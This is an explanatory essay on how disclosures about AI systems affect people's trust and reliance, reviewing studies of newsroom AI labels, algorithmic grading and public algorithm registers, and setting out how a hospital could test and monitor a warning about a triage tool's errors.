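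Prajod and colleagues conclude that detailed disclosures make the loss of trust worse and that a one-line disclosure need not reduce trust. The evidence is thin. The session without disclosure always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the change. Comparing the two groups in the later sessions avoids that problem, but the gap between 14 of 32 and 10 of 36 is small enough to be due to chance. The detailed disclosures also listed more tasks. For lightly edited articles, the single line mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the paragraph mentioned structuring, language and suggestions for fact-checking. Readers may have reacted to the longer list of tasks rather than to the detail itself.

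Source-checking is also a poor measure of distrust here. In interviews, 22 participants said they had checked a source because the topic interested them, and 19 mentioned trust. The increase in source-checking is probably a benefit of disclosure, since O'Neill would want readers to check sources.

The subscription decision had more to do with trust, but also with value for money. One participant saw no point in subscribing to an outlet that makes most of its articles with AI, since he could "just get the news myself". If a reader cancels for that reason, accurate disclosure has helped him make a better decision, because he had been paying for work he thought a journalist had done.

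### People whom an algorithm judges

Unlike newspaper readers, who can choose another paper, students and visa applicants usually have to accept whatever system the institution uses. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied students on an online course who graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to allow for harsh or lenient graders. One group of students saw only their final grade, a second also read how the algorithm had produced it, and a third saw all of this plus the original grades from their fellow students.

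WARC, a marketing research service, puts the number of students at 103. Those who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in all three versions. Kizilcec found that students who got a lower grade than expected trusted it less, unless they had read the explanation. But when they saw the original grades too, the explanation no longer helped.

This result has often served as a warning against too much information, but the number of disappointed students in each version must have been small. Seeing the original grades may also have given students good reason to doubt their final ones, since a student could discover that two classmates had given her essay very different marks or that the algorithm had lowered her score. The short explanation described the procedure without revealing how it had worked in her case, so it could have reassured her even if her grade was wrong.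 Since Kizilcec did not compare a good grading algorithm with a bad one, the experiment can't show which students were right to trust it.

In 2023, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, who studies public administration in the Netherlands, tested separately how access to an algorithm and an explanation of its decision affect trust. Participants in his experiments read about a refused visa or a suspicion of welfare fraud. The explanation raised trust more than knowing that outsiders could examine the algorithm, and it also raised trust in the official to some extent. But the effects differed between the visa and welfare cases. Publishing an agency's code is unlikely on its own to make applicants feel better treated.

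Thinking better of a system is also different from being willing to depend on it, and only the second is trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense. Orgill (2026) told students how an automatic grader for mathematical proofs worked. They then thought it more accurate, but were no more willing to let it grade them on a test. Orgill suggests that their trust may have had little room to rise, since they trusted automatic graders more than students in earlier research had.

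### Public registers of algorithms

Some governments list the algorithms they use in a public register. An entry typically covers what the system does, which body runs it, what data it uses and how a person oversees it. A citizen who suspects that an algorithm helped an agency refuse her benefits could look it up, if the agency has registered it.

Britain made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by that January. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022, after its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly using a risk-scoring algorithm. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 public bodies and found only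 about 5 per cent of them in the register. Both registers have grown since.

A citizen who searches an incomplete register and finds no entry for her benefits office may wrongly conclude that no algorithm was involved, when the office hasn't filed the form. Agencies are probably more likely to leave out systems they expect people to dislike, because they have the least reason to publicise them.

The number of entries in an algorithm register doesn't show how many people read them. Most citizens will never open a register, so any effect on their trust would have to come through someone who does, such as a journalist, researcher or lawyer. These readers are most likely to publicise an entry when they find something wrong with it. A register that works well might therefore lower trust in government for some years, while agencies repair or withdraw the systems that critics have identified. If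 trust rose soon after a register opened, the reason could be either that the algorithms were good or that nobody had examined them.

A survey before and after the opening could not separate these explanations. Trust in government also changes with elections, scandals and the economy, and few of the people surveyed would have heard of the register.

### What people say would make them trust AI

Surveys regularly find strong support for openness. In 2025, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two thirds used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it. A large majority said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had safeguards such as human oversight, reliability monitoring and independent checks.

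Such answers show what people approve of, but they are weak evidence of how people will react. If someone is asked whether she would trust the triage tool more if its maker published the error rate, she will probably imagine a low one. She might feel differently after reading that the tool missed 16 of 80 urgent patients over 75. Her answer also has no consequences for her, and few people will tell an interviewer that they prefer less information.

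The newsroom experiment shows that what people want from disclosure can differ greatly from how they react to it. Of the 34 participants, 22 preferred the detailed disclosure, even though it had the lowest subscription rate. Eleven preferred the single line, and eight of them wanted the option to see more detail. In the experiment with 547 people, participants also thought it important for writers to disclose AI use, but trusted the writers less for having used it.

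Readers can consistently ask for disclosure and then dislike what they learn. A person may want to know whether a restaurant has failed a hygiene inspection so that she can eat elsewhere. Companies are therefore wrong to treat survey answers in favor of disclosure as a forecast of higher trust.

Independent checks may raise trust more than a company's own statements. Almeida, Glaum and Scott (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, report that certification labels made people more willing to adopt AI because they trusted it more. With a label, customers don't have to read the test results, but their trust is only as well founded as the certifier's work.

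### Why people use systems whose makers disclose little

Use of AI has grown quickly while developers have become less open, judging by their falling scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. IBM scored highest in the 2025 edition, yet far more people use ChatGPT than IBM's models. These facts are not enough to show that customers are indifferent to openness.

The trend can't support that conclusion, because other things changed besides disclosure. Suppose a company stops describing its training data in the same year that it releases a much better model and a free version, and its users double in number. Measuring the effect of the secrecy would require knowing how many people would have signed up for the same model with a full description, and the number might have tripled. Comparing companies has the same weakness, since ChatGPT and IBM's models differ in price, fame and purpose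 as well as in documentation.

Customers also have little opportunity to choose a more open developer, because the large developers' training-data summaries are about equally vague. Most end users have never looked at a model card, and a disclosure they haven't read can't directly affect their choice.

People can use a system without trusting it much. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem loses nothing if it is bad. In the Melbourne survey, more people used AI than were willing to trust it. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) compares two countries where, as its title indicates, use differs much more than trust, so the number of users would be an especially misleading measure of trust there.

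Counts of users also give little weight to the buyers most likely to insist on openness. A hospital that refuses to sign a contract until it has seen the error rate for older patients barely affects the statistics on AI use, but its refusal may be why the developer measured that rate.

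## Testing whether a disclosure has worked

Even if a statement of the triage tool's weakness on older patients is accurate and easy to find, it may not help nurses make better decisions. The developer or the hospital can test this with an experiment, and an auditor can repeat it with different nurses.

### Setting up the experiment

1. Collect real past cases with established answers, leaving out any that the developer used for training.
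2. Include plenty of cases that the tool gets wrong.
3. Decide at random which nurses see the statement.
4. For each case, record the nurse's own judgement, show her the tool's answer, and record her final decision.
5. Compare the groups on measures chosen before anyone has seen the results.

If the tool is nearly always right, a nurse who accepts every answer will look as careful as one who checks. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, therefore gave each participant four right and four wrong AI answers to difficult science and maths problems. They gave everyone the same problems for half of the set, to make the groups easy to compare, and drew the rest at random so that the result would not depend on a few hand-picked problems.

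The hospital should randomly assign nurses rather than cases, because a nurse who has read the warning can't forget it for the next patient. If nurses on the same shift are likely to tell each other about the warning, the hospital has to randomly assign whole shifts, and will need more nurses.

Extra text or highlighting can also affect people regardless of its content, so a third group could see a statement of the same length with no useful information. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan made this kind of comparison in an experiment on fake hotel reviews, which Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. People accepted the AI's answers more often with random highlighting than with none.

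### Switching and resisting

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, count only the cases in which a person's first judgement differs from the AI's. If a nurse and the tool both chose "urgent" from the start, her final answer can't show which of them she relied on. In the remaining cases, they calculate two rates:

Switching = cases where she started wrong and switched to right advice / all cases where she started wrong and got right advice

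Resistance = cases where she started right and resisted wrong advice / all cases where she started right and got wrong advice

Their own names for these are "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance".

Suppose two groups of nurses judge past visits, one with the statement of the tool's limits and one without. In each group, a nurse's first judgement differs from the tool's answer 80 times.

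| | Without the statement | With the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 45 of 60 (75%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 6 of 20 (30%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Accepted the tool's advice | 59 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Correct final decisions | 51 of 80 | 56 of 80 |

Nurses with the statement made 5 more correct decisions, although they accepted the advice 11 fewer times. A hospital that tracked only how often its nurses followed the tool might have concluded that the statement was discouraging them from using it, and removed it. Overall accuracy would not have shown clearly whether the statement helped either, since the difference between 51 and 56 correct decisions could easily be due to chance, whereas the rise in resistance from 6 to 14 is much less likely to be.

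The nurses still did worse than the tool, which was right in 60 of the 80 cases. With the statement, they correctly rejected its advice in 14 cases and wrongly rejected it in 18. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when people with the AI do better than either would alone, and these nurses did not meet that standard. The hospital might still be satisfied if most of the 14 were emergencies and most of the 18 were patients who saw a doctor sooner than necessary, so it needs to count the two kinds of mistake separately.

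Reporting both rates matters because they often move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples made people switch to right advice more often than feature-based explanations did. But people who saw examples resisted wrong advice less often than people who had no explanation. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a similar trade-off with advice from several AIs, where people switched more often when the AIs agreed and resisted more often when they didn't.

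Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Another ten measured whether the final decision followed right or wrong advice, but not what the person would have done alone. This second method counts a nurse as overrelying on the tool even when the nurse had already made the same mistake before the tool confirmed it. The last two classified every combination of first judgement, advice and final decision to show when the AI had helped and when it had done harm.

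The switching and resistance rates leave out cases in which the nurse and the tool agree from the start. A nurse who wrongly thinks that a patient can wait may stop looking for warning signs once the tool agrees, and neither rate will reflect that. Both rates also leave out cases in which she and the tool give different wrong answers, which can happen when there are three options, as in the choice between a cold, influenza and dengue in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025). The hospital should therefore also report accuracy over all cases.

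### Better judgement or less acceptance

People can resist more wrong advice simply by rejecting more advice of every kind. Without the statement, the nurses accepted 75 per cent of the right advice and 70 per cent of the wrong advice, so they could hardly tell the two apart. With it, they accepted 70 and 30 per cent. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, expresses this ability as a single number. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check an AI's work:

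*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of wrong advice people reject, *F* is the share of right advice they reject, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A *d*′ of zero means they can't tell wrong advice from right. A positive *c* means they lean towards accepting advice.

The statement raised *d*′ from 0.15 to 1.05 and lowered *c* from 0.60 to zero, so the nurses became better at telling right advice from wrong and also more sceptical of the advice overall. In a small test, someone may reject all the wrong advice, which makes *d*′ infinite. The usual remedy is to add a half to the number of rejections and one to the total, so that 4 out of 4 becomes 4.5 out of 5.

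Guo and colleagues also separate how often people accept advice from how well they choose which advice to accept, and they measure the errors due to each. They compare people with an ideal judge who accepts advice equally often but always picks the best cases. Without the statement, the nurses accepted 59 answers. An ideal judge limited to 59 would have accepted only right ones and got 79 of the 80 cases right. The nurses got 51, so they lost 28 cases by choosing badly which answers to accept and only 1 by accepting too few.

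With the statement, the nurses accepted 48 answers. If they had chosen which 48 to accept perfectly, they would have got 68 cases right, but they got 56. They lost 12 cases by choosing the wrong answers to accept and another 12 by accepting too few. The hospital's next step would be to narrow the warning so that nurses stop doubting the tool where it is reliable.

No real nurse could match this ideal judge, because some of the tool's mistakes look exactly like its right answers. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a more modest benchmark by grouping similar cases. When they applied their method to the law school questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, they found that people accepted the AI's answers somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance only a little. Choosing the wrong answers to accept hurt it far more. An explanation that only made people more cautious would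 not have helped them much.

### What a trust questionnaire adds

A questionnaire is a poor substitute for these tests, though it is cheaper. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers to a questionnaire about trust accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed the AI's recommendations.

Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answers raised the rate at which people switched to right advice from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, a borderline significant result. The rate at which they resisted wrong advice stayed at about 70 per cent. Average trust barely differed, at 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it. People with higher trust scores were more likely to follow the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, so their trust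 did not predict how well they chose.

High trust ratings can also be a warning. In a study by Kraft and colleagues, sleep specialists rated their trust in the AI that gave explanations at 8.8 on average, above the 8.4 they gave their own scoring. Kraft and colleagues took this, together with the specialists' comments, as a strong sign of misplaced trust. Questionnaires are more useful for patients and loan applicants, who have no advice to accept or reject.

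### How many cases the test needs

Suppose nurses follow 60 per cent of the tool's wrong advice, and the hospital hopes that the statement will cut this to 40 per cent. It wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of that size (the test's power), and a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where none exists. The number of cases of wrong advice in each group should be about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

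where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. This gives 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95. If the tool errs in one case out of five, each group has to judge about 475 cases. Resistance takes more, because it counts only cases in which the nurse started right. If she does so in three quarters of the tool's mistakes, each group needs about 630.

The formula is also valid only if every decision is independent, but one nurse's decisions tend to be similar. If each nurse judges *m* cases of wrong advice and the correlation between her decisions is *ρ*, the hospital should multiply the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With five such cases per nurse and a correlation of 0.1, the 95 cases become 133, so the hospital needs 27 nurses in each group.

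Detecting smaller effects requires far larger tests. Palod and colleagues had 25 people in each group, who together judged about 100 wrong answers. People who saw only the AI's answer accepted 54.2 per cent of the wrong ones, and people who also saw arguments for and against it accepted 46.9 per cent. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take more than 700 wrong answers per group, so their result is promising but could be due to chance.

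The hospital can't realistically run the experiment on live patients. The triage tool missed 28 emergencies in 5,000 visits, so collecting 95 missed emergencies for each group would take about 34,000 visits in total. With past cases, the hospital can include as many mistakes as it needs. If half the cases are mistakes, 190 cases per group are enough.

When an AI makes far more mistakes in a test than in normal work, the results need correcting before anyone applies them to that work. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, where half the answers were wrong, people who saw the model's full reasoning judged 60.4 per cent of answers correctly, the same as people who saw arguments on both sides. But those who saw the full reasoning accepted more of the right answers and more of the wrong ones. If the AI had been right 80 per cent of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have judged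 about 69 per cent of answers correctly with the full reasoning and about 65 per cent with the two-sided arguments. The two-sided arguments would then be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. People may also become warier when they see so many mistakes, and no correction can remove that effect.

### Comparing a good system with a bad one

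A stricter test is to show the same form of disclosure for a good system and a bad one. The hospital could build a worse version of the triage tool that misses 100 of the 400 urgent patients in the company's test, instead of 28. Both versions would have the same screen, except that each statement would give the true figures for its own version. The table shows made-up trust scores out of 7.

| What nurses see | Good tool | Bad tool | Difference |
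|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 4.5 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| Polished statement without figures | 5.3 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Statement with error rates | 5.2 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

The polished statement raises trust in the good tool slightly more than the error rates do, so a company that tested only its good tool would choose the statement. But the statement raises trust in the bad tool just as much, so the added trust is unwarranted. When nurses see the error rates, their trust depends on which tool they have. The hospital should compare switching and resistance in the same way, because nurses might say they distrust the bad tool and follow it anyway.

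This design needs about four times as many people as a simple two-group comparison to detect a difference of the same size, which may be why researchers seldom use it. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, had people use two loan-approval models, one about 90 per cent accurate and the other about 65 per cent, with the same kind of explanation for both. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. These averages combine the two models, so they can't show whether the explanations helped people tell the models apart. The study also had only 15 participants for four kinds of explanation. Developers should worry about Sunny's report that people accepted even the worse model more readily if they could follow or question its reasoning.

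A simpler test suits chatbots. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers, one objectively better, and asked which was more trustworthy. Explanations such as source references helped people choose the better answer, but people were also influenced by how clear and practical an answer was and by what they already knew.

### How a good result can mislead

Participants in most experiments have little at stake. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because the participants have nothing to lose. Schemmer and colleagues paid participants 12 cents for each correct decision, and Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents. A nurse who could miss a heart attack has much more reason to check an AI tool's answer, but on a busy night she has much less time to do it.

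Most participants are also novices recruited online, and seven of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review only simulated the AI. Such tests are a cheap way to weed out confusing statements before showing them to nurses, but they are weak evidence that a statement will work in a hospital.

Asking for a first judgement also changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge. If nurses will normally see the tool's answer at once, the hospital should add a group that works that way. It can use other nurses' unaided judgements on the same cases to estimate what this group would have decided alone.

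The effect of novelty is harder to detect in one session. Nurses may read a new warning carefully in its first week and no longer notice it by the tenth, so the hospital should test them again after a few months with fresh cases.

The developer may also have replaced the model by then. Jacovi and colleagues quote a researcher whose trust in his word processor becomes "tentative and skeptical" after every upgrade, but users of an AI tool may not know it has changed. The hospital can keep its test cases and run each new version on them before nurses use it. If the new version makes most of its mistakes on younger patients, nurses who follow the old warning will check the wrong people, and the earlier result will no longer apply.

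Many tools now write text, for which there may be no single right answer. An auditor can still test how well people catch factual errors by inserting a known number of false statements into summaries of patients' records, then counting how many false statements people correct and how many true ones they wrongly change. The test does not measure whether people notice that a summary has left out something important.

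### What to monitor after release

In normal use, the hospital will not know what nurses would have decided alone. In one in fifty cases, chosen at random, it could have the screen ask for the nurse's judgement before showing the tool's answer. At a minute each, this would take less than two hours per 5,000 visits. It would show whether nurses are increasingly accepting the tool's answers, but the sample would include too few missed emergencies to measure resistance. For those, the hospital has to review every patient who waited and turned out to be urgent, and record whether the nurse saw the warning and made her own assessment.

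It should also record how often nurses overrule the tool, and how often they are right. If they overrule it less after an update, the tool may have improved or they may have stopped checking. The share of the tool's mistakes that nurses catch will show which happened. A bank that gives reasons for refusing loans can similarly count how many applicants dispute a fact and how many are right. More successful disputes would be good evidence that the reasons are useful, even if satisfaction scores fall.

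When the hospital revises the statement, it can introduce the new wording ward by ward, in random order. Wards that still have the old wording serve as a comparison group, so a change in the flu season or the staff is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the wording. The hospital should decide beforehand what result would make it go back to the old version.
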